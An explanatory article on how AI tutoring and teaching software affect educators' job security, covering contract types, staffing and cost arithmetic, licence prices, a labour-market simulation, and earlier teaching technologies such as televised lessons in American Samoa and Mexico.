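# Educators' job insecurity when AI replaces human teaching

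## Teaching jobs, how they are staffed, and what job insecurity means

Job insecurity among educators is the worry that a teaching job, or the things that make it worth having, may not last. Teachers have long worried about falling enrolment and tight budgets. AI gives them a new reason to worry, because schools, universities and tutoring companies can now buy software to explain topics, set questions, mark answers and deliver lectures, which they otherwise pay people to do.

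Whether the software takes anyone's job depends on how well it teaches, on contracts, and on the rules that set how many teachers a school must employ. Often it also depends on whether anyone held the post to begin with.

### Who teaches, and on what terms

Licensed schoolteachers in most public systems have fairly secure jobs. In most US states, a new public-school teacher first serves a probationary period of a few years, during which the school district can simply decline to renew the contract. After that, the district must show cause and offer a hearing before dismissing the teacher. In France and much of Germany, schoolteachers are civil servants, and dismissal is even rarer. These protections don't prevent job cuts when budgets shrink. A US district short of money can declare a "reduction in force" and lay off teachers who have done nothing wrong, often starting with the most recent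 hires. Private schools mostly hire teachers on one-year contracts.

Classroom assistants help individual pupils or small groups under a teacher's direction, and they have much less job protection than teachers. Schools usually pay them by the hour, so a school can cut an assistant's week from thirty hours to twenty without dismissing anyone. But in the United States, if a disabled child's legally binding education plan requires an assistant's support, the school has to change the plan before it can cut the post. Many private tutors are self-employed or work as contractors for an online platform, so they lose income as soon as families stop booking.

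Universities have the widest gap between safe and unsafe jobs. A professor with tenure can normally stay until retirement unless the university proves serious misconduct or incompetence, closes the programme, or faces a financial emergency. Contingent staff work on part-time, fixed-term or per-course contracts, so a university can reduce their numbers without dismissing anyone by not offering the next contract. They made up 68.2 percent of faculty in the United States in fall 2023, according to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), a professional association and union.

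Contingent staff are the easiest for a university to drop, but they are also cheap, so dropping them saves the least per course. According to the AAUP's *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession, 2025-26* (2026), a part-time lecturer earned an average of $4,093 for a standard three-credit course in 2024–25. Only 30.6 percent of institutions contributed to medical insurance for any of the lecturers they paid by the course, while 99 percent of full-time faculty were eligible for medical benefits.

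Graduate assistants rank below them. They are research students who run seminars and mark work in return for a stipend, usually on appointments of a term or a year. Markers only mark work, and are paid by the hour or by the script. Neither group normally has any claim to further work. A course can depend heavily on both and still have a tenured professor as its instructor of record, the person officially responsible for the course and its grades. Job losses among these workers may also be hard to see in official figures. Nearly 12 percent of the instructional staff that US colleges report to the federal government have no faculty status, and the AAUP points out that reports on the academic workforce often leave them out.

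### What sets the number of posts

The number of teaching posts depends mainly on how many students enrol, how large the classes are and how many classes each teacher takes. Those classes fill only part of a teacher's working week. In the China Education Daily article *实现教育2030目标需新增5000万名教师*, 穆 (2026) cites a brief by UNESCO and its partners that puts average classroom time at 19 hours in a working week of about 60. Much of the remainder is unpaid preparation, marking and administration. Sixty hours looks high for an average, but even with a lower figure, teachers would still do much of their work outside the classroom. A tool that halves marking time therefore shortens the teacher's week but doesn't change the number of posts, unless the employer gives each teacher more classes.

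A school can fill only the teaching posts it can afford, and rising enrolment does not guarantee more posts. The AAUP reports that state funding for US public higher education rose 4.3 percent in fiscal year 2025, but enrolment grew by about 4.5 percent, and funding per student fell by 2.9 percent after inflation.

Laws set minimums for some of these staffing levels. Florida's constitution, for instance, caps core classes at 18 students up to third grade, 22 in the middle grades and 25 in high school, and many countries require nurseries to keep a fixed ratio of adults to children. Universities seldom face such exact limits, so a dean is freer than a school principal to double the size of a course.

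### Job insecurity, quantitative and qualitative

In 1984, the management scholars Leonard Greenhalgh and Zehava Rosenblatt defined job insecurity as "perceived powerlessness to maintain desired continuity in a threatened job situation". *Subtle Cutback Management and Exhaustion*, a study of Dutch and Belgian employees, quotes this classic definition.

The definition excludes some people. A lecturer who plans to retire in June does not desire continuity, so a job cut in September does not threaten her. A teacher who is confident that his union can block a layoff faces a threat but does not feel powerless. Because the definition concerns perception, an unfounded rumour can make a whole department insecure, and staff who are unaware of a real plan to cut their jobs do not count as insecure.

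Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt recognized that people also fear losing valued features of a job they expect to keep. Later researchers named the two fears separately. *Subtle Cutback Management and Exhaustion* credits the terms to Ashford, Lee and Bobko in 1989, though other psychologists cite work from ten years later. Quantitative insecurity is the fear of losing the job. A part-time lecturer feels it when her college announces an AI-made version of her writing course and she doubts that anyone will offer her the course again. Qualitative insecurity is the fear that the job's pay, prospects, autonomy or working conditions will get worse. A mathematics teacher may be sure of keeping his job but still dread having to supervise the class while software does the explaining.

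Psychologists use questionnaires to measure both quantitative job insecurity, the fear of losing a job, and qualitative job insecurity, the fear that the job will get worse. Tanimoto, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Are profiles of job insecurity associated with health‐related indicators among faculty*, analysed answers from 2,729 academics with doctorates at Swedish public universities. The questionnaire included "I'm afraid I will lose my job" for the first kind and "I think that my job will change for the worse in the near future" for the second. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 1.69 for fear of losing the job and 2.37 for fear that it would get worse.

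Contract type only partly predicted these feelings. Tanimoto and colleagues sorted the respondents into five groups by their answers. In the most secure group, 95 percent had permanent contracts, but so did 42 percent of the most insecure group. This may be partly specific to Sweden, where a "permanent" researcher can hold a post that lasts only as long as her grants. Of those invited to take part, 39 percent replied. The questionnaires went out in autumn 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, so the results are best read as a baseline for academic job insecurity before generative AI.

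The AAUP's *Artificial Intelligence and Academic Professions*, published in May 2025, reports on a more recent survey of the association's members. About 500 of the 5,000 people invited replied, and members with strong views were probably more likely to reply. Of those who replied, 76 percent said that AI had made enthusiasm for the job at least somewhat worse, and 40 percent said the same of academic freedom, both of which are qualitative losses. At least 95 percent also thought it important to improve job security and wages as AI spreads, but agreement was just as high on data privacy and accessibility, so the figure is a poor guide to how many expect to lose their jobs.

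### Four forms of AI instruction

The mildest form is an AI tutor used alongside a teacher. An AI tutor is software that explains material, asks questions and gives feedback without a human writing each reply. The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) uses Khanmigo, from the non-profit Khan Academy, as its main example. As a student works on an essay or a mathematics problem, the program checks her understanding at each stage and offers hints without giving the answer. The teacher can follow her progress and step in if she gets stuck.

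The National Academies explain that public schools could never afford a human tutor for every child because one-to-one teaching costs so much more than teaching a class. An AI tutor of this kind therefore mostly does work in schools that nobody was previously paid to do. Private tutors are in a worse position because they sell one-to-one help.

In other schools, software provides the academic instruction and chooses each student's next exercise based on her earlier answers, while an adult called a guide supervises and motivates students. The guide may know little about the subject. This is a different job from teaching, though a visitor might notice little difference from an ordinary school because there is still an adult in the room.

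In a machine-made course, a language model drafts the syllabus, readings, lecture scripts and quizzes before term starts, and a member of staff may check them. The university can then rerun the course each year with little further teaching labour. It often still wants a human instructor of record to answer for the grades, and perhaps a few markers. People who study academic work call this splitting of one job into design, delivery, marking and support "unbundling". Once a university has unbundled a course, it can pay for each part separately or give some parts to machines.

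An avatar is a synthetic face and voice that delivers lessons. Staff type in a script and the program produces a video, so they can update or translate a lecture without filming again. Some avatars copy a real lecturer, which raises the question of who controls the likeness after the lecturer leaves. An avatar can only present on its own, but when combined with an AI tutor it can also take questions, and then it does a fair part of what students see a lecturer do.

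### How paid work disappears

Dismissal is the most visible way to lose teaching work, and for staff with strong contracts it is also the slowest and most contested. Employers who want fewer teachers can often rely on attrition instead, which means not replacing those who resign or retire. A district that loses one in ten teachers each year and hires nobody will have 81 left out of every 100 after two years, without layoffs. Attrition has become faster because more teachers are leaving. Sparks (2025) reported in Education Week that primary teachers worldwide now quit at nearly twice the rate of a decade ago.

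Educators can also lose hours or pay while staying employed. An assistant may get fewer hours, or a part-time lecturer may go from four courses to two. A school may also reclassify the job by abolishing the post of teacher, creating a post of guide or "learning coach" on a lower pay scale, and inviting the same person to apply. Headcount statistics don't show either kind of loss.

The remaining way to reduce the number of teachers is to make classes larger. Six hundred pupils fill 24 classes of 25, but only 20 classes of 30. If an employer believes that an AI tutor lets one teacher handle the extra five pupils, it needs fewer teachers for the same enrolment, and those who stay have more pupils each.

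None of these routes is unique to AI. Displacement, in the strict sense, is the loss of paid human work because a machine now does it. A college that loses a tenth of its students, cuts a tenth of its lecturers and buys an AI tutor in the same year may not have displaced anyone.

### The teacher shortage

Job insecurity may seem odd when the world is short of teachers. UNESCO's latest estimate, from World Teachers' Day on October 5, 2026, is that the world needs 50 million more by 2030. Primary and secondary schools need 44 million of these and pre-primary education needs 6 million, according to Xinhua's *Global demand for additional teachers projected at 50 mln by 2030* (2026). The world now has 107 million teachers.

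UNESCO expects 58 percent of the demand for 50 million teachers to come from replacing those who leave, according to Free Press Journal's *UNESCO Warns Of Global Teacher Crisis, Says 50 Million More Teachers Needed* (2026). The "more" in the title is slightly misleading, because about 29 million would be replacements and only about 21 million would be additions to the workforce.

During a teacher shortage, AI's effect on jobs depends on whether a school uses it to fill a vacancy or to replace a current teacher. If a school advertises for a physics teacher, finds nobody and gives the class to software, no teacher has lost a job, and the students may well be better off than with no physics at all. If the software takes over a class that a physics teacher was already teaching, that teacher has lost work. But suppose the physics teacher retires and the school, having seen the software, never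 advertises. No current teacher has lost anything, yet a job that would have existed is gone, and from outside it looks much like a vacancy for which no one applied. The difference is whether the school was seriously trying to hire, at a wage that a qualified person would accept. A stopgap can also become permanent if the money for the salary is spent on something else in the meantime.

Teachers can face job insecurity during a shortage, in part because UNESCO's figure counts the teachers required for every child to have schooling, not the funded posts waiting for applicants. EdSurge's *The World's Classrooms Are Short 44 Million Teachers* (2025) described both the shortage and a lack of money to train or keep teachers. A country can need a hundred thousand more teachers, have no budget to hire them, and lay off some of the teachers it already employs in a bad year.

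The need is also unevenly spread. Education International's *Education leaders call for urgent action to address global crisis* (2025) reports that sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 15 million of the missing teachers and Southern Asia for 7.8 million, compared with nearly 5 million in Europe and North America. A history teacher laid off in Ohio cannot readily fill a post in Niger, or even a physics post in the next town. The estimate is even less reassuring for lecturers and private tutors, because it covers only pre-primary to secondary schooling.

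Bad working conditions can contribute to both teacher shortages and job insecurity. According to 穆, teachers earned less than professionals with similar qualifications in about two-fifths of the 68 countries that UNESCO and its partners examined. Teachers leave, and UN News (2024) noted that the shortage leads to larger classes, which make the job worse for those who stay. A minister who has classrooms without teachers and too little money to hire them has an obvious reason to buy software, and teachers who still have posts can see that it would be used in their classrooms too.

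## When software in place of teachers saves money

Teaching software is an added expense, so it saves money only if schools then spend less on something else, and most school spending goes on staff. A minister who buys it because there is no money for teachers may therefore not save anything. Timetable arithmetic shows how much less schools could spend and how many posts would be lost.

### The staffing formula

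Every pupil who sits in one lesson uses up one pupil-period, so 600 pupils with six lessons a day use 3,600. A teacher with 25 pupils in the room supplies 25 pupil-periods per lesson, or 125 a day if she teaches five lessons. Dividing the first total by the second gives the number of full-time teachers:

teachers needed = (students × periods per student) ÷ (class size × periods per teacher)

For this school the answer is 3,600 ÷ 125, or 28.8. The 0.8 is a part-time post.

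*Technical guidance for users of the primary school ICFP workbook* (2019), from England's Department for Education, defines a "contact ratio" as the share of the timetable that the average teacher spends teaching. Multiplying it by the average class size gives the number of pupils per teacher. Teachers who take five periods out of six have a contact ratio of 0.83, so classes of 25 mean about 20.8 pupils per teacher. Dividing the average cost of a teacher by the part of each pupil's funding that is available for teachers gives the number of pupils per teacher that the school can afford. If it can afford only one teacher for every 23 pupils, it has to enlarge its classes, give its teachers more lessons, teach fewer lessons or find more money.

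The OECD's *Which factors influence teachers' salary cost?* applies this reasoning to whole countries, using hours instead of periods and multiplying by salary to get the cost of teachers per pupil. The Netherlands pays its primary teachers about 40 percent more than Spain does, yet the two countries spend nearly the same on teachers per pupil, partly because Dutch teachers teach 236 more hours a year.

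The formula does not include teaching methods, so even an excellent AI tutor can leave the number of teaching posts unchanged. To cut posts, the school has to put more pupils in each class, give each teacher more classes, or have pupils spend fewer periods with a teacher.

### A school of 600 pupils

Suppose the school uses software to teach two of the six daily periods. Pupils then spend four periods a day with teachers, so the school needs 2,400 ÷ 125, or 19.2, teachers. Someone still has to be in the room for the two software periods. If each guide supervises 50 pupils at a time for five periods a day, the school needs 4.8 guides.

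Suppose also that a teacher costs $90,000 a year and a guide $50,000, round numbers chosen for illustration. The original 28.8 teachers cost $2,592,000, or $4,320 per pupil. The OECD averages are similar, at $3,993 in primary schools and $4,444 in lower secondary, but exclude employers' pension and social security contributions. The new staff cost $1,968,000, so the school saves $624,000, or $1,040 per pupil, before it pays for licences and devices.

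Most of the result depends on the guides:

| Who supervises the two software periods | Teachers | Guides | Staff cost | Saving per pupil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software, teachers take all six periods | 28.8 | 0 | $2,592,000 | – |
| Guides on $50,000, groups of 50 | 19.2 | 4.8 | $1,968,000 | $1,040 |
| Guides on $90,000, groups of 50 | 19.2 | 4.8 | $2,160,000 | $720 |
| Guides on $50,000, groups of 25 | 19.2 | 9.6 | $2,208,000 | $640 |
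| Guides on $90,000, groups of 25 | 19.2 | 9.6 | $2,592,000 | $0 |

In the last row, the school has bought software but saved nothing, because it still has the same number of adults, on the same pay, with groups of the same size. A school saves money only if it also makes groups larger or employs lower-paid adults.

The school could save the $720 without buying anything, by putting 50 pupils in front of a teacher for two periods a day. It doesn't because parents would object and the pupils would probably learn less. The software may make a group of 50, or an adult who doesn't know the subject, acceptable to parents and regulators. Universities have similarly cut the cost of some courses by moving them online, where one set of recorded lectures can serve far more students.

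Removing the guides altogether would raise the saving to $1,440 per pupil, but schools have reasons besides child safety to keep them. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials in which primary pupils used an AI literacy platform either independently or with a human tutor who worked on their engagement but did not teach. Nearly half of the pupils working independently never used the platform, even though the school had set aside time for it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. The human tutors added only one to four minutes a week, so even with a guide, pupils may not use the software for the two periods it is supposed to fill.

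The saving also takes time. If the school avoids layoffs and loses a tenth of its teachers each year, it needs about four years to get from 28.8 teachers to 19.2, and until then it pays for both guides and surplus teachers. The departures also have to come from the subjects the software covers. If it covers mathematics and English, a retirement in the history department doesn't reduce the surplus. Where the law caps class sizes, the school may not be able to use the larger groups. If Florida's limit of 25 in core high-school classes applied to the software periods, the only saving left would come from employing lower-paid adults.

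### What the licences cost

Licences for school AI tutors cost far less than these sums. Khan Academy's *Find the best plans for your schools* lists a price of $10 per student per year for up to 1,000 students, including the Khanmigo tutor, and teachers' accounts are free. The school of 600 would pay $6,000, about a fifteenth of the cost of one teacher. When Khanmigo was new, districts paid $60 per student. THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023) reported a cut to $35, which Khan Academy attributed to lower computing costs.

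Large districts can pay even less. SchoolAI's *Order Form* for Frisco, a Texas district, lists 62,500 licences at $4.54 each for 2026–27, a total of $283,800. The program doesn't replace a teacher. The district's agenda item, *Act on agreement with SchoolAI* (2026), calls students' use of it "teacher-driven" because teachers set up the activities in which students talk to it.

List prices don't always reflect what a program costs to provide. Khan Academy's *Oklahoma Districts Invited to Join a Reimagined, AI-Powered Learning Experience* offers Oklahoma districts the product for $2 or $5 per student in 2026–27, with local donors covering most of the cost. A district that cut teaching posts because of such a price could face a higher one if the donors withdrew. But even at $60 per pupil, the school with groups of 50 would still save $980.

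The cost of the largest university contract is of a similar order. California State University pays OpenAI $13 million a year for ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities, under a three-year renewal that Local News Matters (2026) reported in May. California State University (2026) puts its enrolment at more than 470,000, so the contract costs just under $28 per student, or about $24 per person if its 63,000 staff are included. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47 percent of students and staff have activated their accounts, so the cost per activated account is about $52.

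The price has risen since the first contract. The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026), an analysis of a bill on faculty jobs, puts it at $16.9 million for February 2025 to July 2026, or roughly $11.3 million a year. The new contract also covers graduates for up to a year after they leave.

Spending on ChatGPT Edu can leave less money for lecturers, even though the software doesn't teach any of the university's courses. At $4,093 per course, the national average the AAUP found for part-time lecturers, $13 million would pay for nearly 3,200 courses a year. Local News Matters reports that the university faces $144 million in budget cuts and that faculty members petitioned against the contract before its renewal. Cancelling it would have covered about 9 percent of the cuts. A lecturer who loses a course because of the cuts may reasonably feel that she lost it to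 the software, even though it does none of her work and so hasn't strictly displaced her.

Class size affects the cost per student much more than licence fees do. Using the same pay figure, a course that costs $4,093 to teach costs $164 per student in a class of 25 and $82 in a class of 50. Doubling the class size therefore saves $82 per student in a single course, about three times what the university pays OpenAI per student for the whole year.

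Schools have costs beyond the software licence. Sequeira (2026), in *Schools Spend Billions on AI*, describes the legal, privacy and security reviews that usually come before a purchase, and reports that districts do much of this work on their own. Sumner County in Tennessee tried one reading tool in a single classroom for five days, then in half of its sixth-grade classrooms, before deciding to continue. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from a company that later went bankrupt. Many purchases also go largely unused. A report by the software company Instructure found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools, of which students and educators typically used four.

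Even if devices, support and training cost $200 per pupil a year, a generous estimate, the school in the worked example would still save about $830 per pupil with groups of 50 and about $430 with groups of 25. If guides for groups of 25 earned teachers' pay, the school would lose $210 per pupil.

### Why teaching keeps getting more expensive

The pressure to look for such savings is older than AI. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol, working with William Bowen on the finances of theatres and orchestras, described what people now call Baumol's cost disease. Performing a string quartet takes four players half an hour, as it did two centuries ago. A factory worker makes many times more goods per hour than in the past, and factory wages have risen with output. Orchestras have to raise pay too or lose their musicians to other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured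 goods, even when the orchestra is well run.

If output per worker in the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year and wages keep pace, wages double in 35 years. If schools match those wages and one teacher still teaches 25 pupils at a time, each lesson costs twice as much in real terms. A richer country can afford that, but only if taxpayers let school budgets grow faster than prices.

The OECD's figures only partly fit this account. The salary cost of teachers per primary pupil rose by an average of 20 percent after inflation between 2015 and 2023. Primary teachers' pay rose by an average of 7 percent, so higher pay alone cannot explain the increase. The OECD attributes it to demographic change and political decisions, and notes that classes got smaller in about two-thirds of its member countries. In Italy and Korea, classes shrank largely because there were fewer children.

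Schools struggle to offset rising wages with higher productivity. By the usual measure, a teacher becomes more productive when she teaches more pupils, but most parents would call that a worse education. AI tutors appeal to finance ministries because they could allow more pupils per adult without lowering quality. They also get cheaper while wages rise, so a switch that is barely worthwhile for a school this year may be clearly worthwhile in ten years, even if the software teaches no better than it does now.

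### Whether cheaper teaching creates more work for teachers

New machines don't always reduce employment in the trades that adopt them. *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) summarizes two opposing effects that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo distinguish. The displacement effect is the loss of people's work to machines. The productivity effect increases employment because lower costs lead to more output, which requires more people for the tasks that machines don't do. Peterson includes the creation of new human tasks, such as the job of guide, in the productivity effect, but Acemoglu and Restrepo treat it separately and call it reinstatement.

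In the school of 600, displacement removes 9.6 teaching posts. The productivity effect depends on what happens to the $624,000. If the school spends it all on teachers, for smaller classes or new subjects, it can hire 6.9 of them, which reduces the net loss to 2.7 teaching posts, and it also has the 4.8 new guides. If the government takes the money back, the school loses all 9.6 posts. The school could instead keep all 28.8 teachers, have them supervise the software periods in groups of 50, and use the lessons this frees to cut its other classes from 25 pupils to 20, in which case nobody would lose a post but the school would save nothing.

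A business could also cut its prices to sell more. Economists measure how much sales respond to price by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If a tutoring company cuts its price by 10 percent and families buy 20 percent more hours, it takes in more money and may well need more tutors.

State schools mostly can't attract more pupils by making lessons cheaper, because families pay no fee that could fall and children have to attend anyway. Public universities have more room to grow, but governments often plan their enrolment. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, California State University was expected under the state's 2025–26 budget to add 10,161 full-time-equivalent students in 2026–27, for a total of 360,160 in-state undergraduates. Cheaper courses would not by themselves raise that number.

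When enrolment is fixed, cheaper teaching can create work for teachers only if the authorities choose to buy more teaching per student. Governments sometimes do this. According to the OECD, France and Ireland deliberately reduced primary class sizes to help disadvantaged communities. But governments are much less likely to do this when they are cutting budgets, which is also when money-saving software looks most attractive. The outlook is better in countries that have far too few teachers for their children and some money to spend. They could use the savings to open more classrooms, and the productivity effect would then work much as it does in a growing industry.

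### A simulated job market with AI applicants

Fofanah (2026) explores these effects in *Displacement Is Endogenous* with a computer simulation of 300 human job seekers and 25 firms, each starting with eight positions. AI systems enter the market as workers and apply to five firms in every period, while people find openings more slowly. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant and add positions when they expect the revenue from another worker to cover that worker's cost. The price they get falls as they sell more, and wages are fixed. Fofanah ran each version 30 times and compared it with matching runs without AI.

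Surprisingly, expensive AI harms human employment more than cheap AI. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when an AI worker costs 70 percent of a human wage, by 7.0 points at 80 percent, and by 9.2 points when AI costs the same as a person.

In the model, cheaper AI leads to more dismissals, but it also makes expansion profitable. A firm dismisses someone only if 12 periods of savings exceed the cost of firing, which is twice the human wage for one period. AI at 70 percent of the wage saves 3.6 times that wage over the 12 periods, so the firm goes ahead. At 90 percent it saves only 1.2 times the wage, and dismissals stop. Firms end up with 312 positions when AI costs 70 percent of the wage and 277 when it costs the same as a person, and some of the additional positions go to people. When AI is expensive, firms stay small and AI applicants still win many of the openings, because they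 apply constantly and never hold out for better pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo make a related point about "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough to replace workers but save too little to create much new demand.

Fofanah describes the model's numbers as stylized, so they illustrate a mechanism and don't forecast any real market. Even the mechanism is doubtful for public schools, because the price-gap result depends on firms expanding when their costs fall. When demand responds more weakly to price than in the main version, AI priced at 70 percent of the wage raises unemployment by 7.2 points instead of 4.1. When firms can't change their number of positions, the increase is 23.7 points. A school with fixed enrolment is closer to this last case, but 23.7 would be a poor estimate for schools because each simulated AI worker fills a whole position, with no guide and no legal limit.

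Fofanah's prices don't match those in the worked school either. There, the licences and guides with groups of 50 cost $246,000, or 28 percent of the $864,000 cost of the teachers they replace, which is well below the lowest price Fofanah tested. With groups of 25, the figure is 56 percent if guides earn $50,000 and just over 100 percent if they earn teachers' pay. At that last price, the simulated firms keep filling openings with AI, but a school would have little reason to buy the software unless it couldn't find a teacher.

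Fofanah's model assumes fixed wages, which suits public schools quite well because most of them pay teachers on set scales. Its finding about job protection also suits them. When Fofanah made firing so expensive that dismissals stopped, AI priced at 70 percent of the wage still left about five fewer people in work, entirely because AI filled openings. A school that replaces teachers with software as they retire reduces its staff in much the same way, and a contract that forbids layoffs would not prevent it.

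Private education is closer to the simulated market because a tutoring company or an online university can lower its fees, advertise and take on more students. With cheap AI, it might need more people to sell, to supervise or to teach what the software can't. But it doesn't have to lower its fees. Alpha School, a US private chain in which software provides the academic teaching, charges tens of thousands of dollars a year at most of its campuses.

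## What earlier teaching technologies did to teachers' jobs

Schools and universities taught with machines long before chatbots. Some of these projects kept every teacher, and others used far fewer. Studies of several projects were good enough to show what students learned.

### Television in American Samoa

American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific, began televised lessons on October 4, 1964 (Hack Education, 2015). Governor H. Rex Lee wanted to modernise the village schools within a few years, and Congress paid for a television system and thirty new elementary schools. Time's *Growing Up in Samoa* describes teachers from the US mainland giving the lessons from a studio outside Pago Pago. Every classroom had a 23-inch screen and a Samoan teacher, who followed up each broadcast using a lesson guide. Two years after the launch, four out of five schoolchildren spent a quarter to a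 third of their class time watching.

The Samoan teachers stayed in the classroom, but the television studio now did much of the explaining and set the timetable. Psychologists would call this a qualitative loss rather than a quantitative one. In *A Study Of The Attitudes Of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television*, Faleali'i (1976) surveyed the territory's teachers and got 240 usable replies to 350 questionnaires. The teachers did not see television as a threat to their employment. Their answers on this point varied with in-service training and support from administrators, but not with age or experience. By then the schools had used television for twelve years, and its role was already shrinking.

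President Johnson visited a school four years after the launch and said that Samoan children were learning twice as fast as before. Nobody could check this, because nobody had tested the children systematically before the broadcasts began. Wilbur Schramm, a Stanford communications scholar whose reports had persuaded Johnson, was much less enthusiastic after nine years of broadcasts. His *ITV in American Samoa* reported some improvement in English but a very high cost per student, because an expensive system served a small population. Resistance was stronger in the upper grades. By 1980 television played only a minor part in lessons, and many classroom sets no longer worked.

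### One teacher and a television in rural Mexico

Mexico had too few qualified secondary teachers willing to work in remote villages. In 1968 it introduced the Telesecundaria, or TV-school, a lower secondary school for pupils aged about 12 to 15 with broadcast lessons and one teacher per class. The system still runs and enrols about 1.4 million students, a fifth of all pupils at that level (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025, *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*).

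Each hour typically starts with a 15-minute broadcast, which specialists write and record in a studio, followed by 35 minutes of classwork. The teacher in the room leads the discussion, answers questions and marks homework and exams in every subject. In an ordinary school, six to eight subject teachers share that work for each class. TV-schools cost about half as much per student to run as ordinary schools, even though they average only 76 students.

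Telesecundaria saves money by dropping specialist teachers rather than by running large classes. Its classes have only 15 to 30 pupils, so its 1.4 million students fill about 47,000 to 93,000 of them. Most classes have their own teacher, though in the smallest schools one teacher covers several grades. Telesecundaria therefore created tens of thousands of teaching jobs, mostly in places that had no secondary school. Unlike specialist jobs, these are for generalists who follow a script, and in 2001 an estimated 40 percent of the people doing them had no formal training for the role.

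Few specialists can have lost work directly to the TV-schools, because Fabregas and Navarro-Sola find that most TV-school students would otherwise have been out of school. But in 1993 Mexico made lower secondary education compulsory, so the government had to find places for these children. TV-schools let it do so with fewer teachers, and it never hired the specialists whom ordinary schools would have needed.

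Some 13,000 TV-schools opened at different times and places between 1980 and 2000, which let Fabregas and Navarro-Sola measure their long-run effects. They compared people young enough to attend when their municipality got many TV-schools with people slightly too old, and made the same comparison in municipalities that got few. In the 2010 census, the younger group was 8 percentage points more likely to have finished lower secondary school, had 0.4 more years of education, and earned about 8 percent more per hour. These averages cover everyone in the area, including people who never attended a TV-school. Each additional year of schooling raised hourly wages by 10 to 19 percent, about as much as a year in an ordinary school.

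In *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education*, Borghesan and Vasey (2024) compared TV-schools, where one teacher works with televised lessons, with schools staffed by specialist teachers. They studied more than 120,000 pupils who had both kinds of school within 15 kilometres. Before they started, future TV-school pupils scored 47 points lower in mathematics than the others, but by ninth grade they scored 28 points higher.

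Different kinds of pupils choose different schools, so Borghesan and Vasey used distance to separate the school's effect from differences between pupils. A pupil whose primary school is closer to a TV-school is more likely to go there, for reasons that have little to do with talent. The researchers estimated that one year in a TV-school instead of an ordinary one raised scores by 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Spanish. The mathematics gain would lift an average pupil past about 14 in every 100 classmates.

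This result, remarkable for a technology from the 1960s, rests on the assumption that distance is unrelated to ability, which Borghesan and Vasey tested in several ways but could not prove. It probably also depends on how good the alternative was. Fabregas and Navarro-Sola note that in rich countries, where ordinary teaching is better, studies often find that pupils learn less when technology replaces it. Both studies covered broadcasts with a teacher present, so they cannot show what the broadcasts would achieve alone.

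### Florida's computer labs

In 2010, Miami-Dade, the fourth-largest school district in the United States, replaced classroom teachers with online ones in some high-school courses. Florida's limit of 25 students in core high-school classes came fully into force that year, with fines for districts that broke it. Online courses were exempt, even if students took them inside a school. The district therefore sent about 5,500 high-school students to computer labs for one or more courses. Certified teachers from Florida Virtual School, a state-run online school, taught them remotely by email, phone and text, while a facilitator supervised the room.

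*Implementing Online Learning Labs in Schools and Districts* (Bakia, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the labs' first year. Facilitators did not need a teaching certificate, so one person could supervise students in any mix of subjects. Each facilitator had about 150 students on average, and some had to keep in touch with more than 40 online teachers. At one school, one facilitator was responsible for nearly 90 students in three different rooms during some periods, and many of those students fell too far behind to pass.

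*Utilizing Online Education in Florida to Meet Mandated Class Size Limitations* (Mattox, 2012) reports that the president of the local teachers' union called the labs "cheap education". Supporters liked the low cost. The Fordham Institute's *An e(z)-way around class-size mandates* praised the district for cutting costs and told the unions to get used to it.

It is unclear whether the labs were cheap. A teacher with six classes of 25 also has 150 students, so in the first year the labs needed about as many adults on site as ordinary classes would have. The district paid for 39 facilitators, most of whom had come from its central office. Each cost about $80,000 with benefits, which was not obviously less than a Florida teacher cost at the time. Bakia and colleagues estimate that the state paid roughly $2.8 million for the online teaching, on top of the $3.1 million for facilitators. At $80,000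 each, the combined $5.9 million would have paid for more than 70 teachers. Around 30 teachers could have taught the students' courses, which would have filled about 160 year-long classes of 25.

That comparison is rough, because ordinary classes are never all exactly full and would also have needed rooms, but it explains why the labs appealed to Miami-Dade. The state paid for the online teachers, federal stimulus money paid for the facilitators, and the district avoided an estimated $3.5 million in fines.

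Bakia and colleagues describe no layoffs. The labs allowed the district to hire fewer additional teachers to meet the class-size limit, and administrators expected that they would have met more resistance if the labs had replaced existing classes. Several schools without a district-paid facilitator used their own teachers, who took on extra periods for extra pay.

Students passed about 69 percent of the half-year courses they took. Boys, minority students and students from poor families were less likely to complete their courses. Without a comparison with ordinary classes, the pass rate doesn't show whether teaching in the labs was poor. Education Week reported in 2012 that Florida Virtual School had no data on whether lab students did better than students who took its courses entirely online. By then 44 Florida districts had such labs.

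Many parents said nobody had told them about the labs. Schools that asked for a signature beforehand met less resistance. Bakia and colleagues recommended better information, student orientation and labs of no more than 30 to 40 students. The district kept the facilitators and, according to Mattox, enrolled about 10,000 students in the second year.

### Virtual charter schools

Virtual charter schools are publicly funded, independently run schools whose students work from home, so the only adult with them is usually a parent. Education Week (2015) reported that around 200,000 students in 26 states attended one full-time in 2015, when three research groups published a joint study of the schools.

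Online charter schools employ far fewer teachers per student than other public schools. Mathematica (2015) found 29.9 students per full-time teacher in online charters, 20.0 in other charter schools and 17.4 in conventional public schools. Teaching the 200,000 online charter students at the conventional ratio would have required about 4,800 more teachers than at the online ratio.

Most of the online charter schools in the survey had no tutors, teaching aides or instructional assistants, according to Education Week. The typical student got three to six hours of live teaching a week, including less than about an hour of individual help. Principals said their biggest challenge was keeping students engaged.

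The Center for Research on Education Outcomes (CREDO) at Stanford University compared each online student's progress with that of students in ordinary public schools who had the same background and similar earlier test scores. Education Next's *Online Charters Mostly Don't Work* reports that online students gained 0.25 standard deviations less in mathematics over a year and 0.10 less in reading. CREDO translated these figures into 180 and 72 fewer days of learning. The standard deviations are more reliable, because the conversion treats 0.25 standard deviations as one 180-day school year, which taken literally would mean that the average online student learned no mathematics at all.

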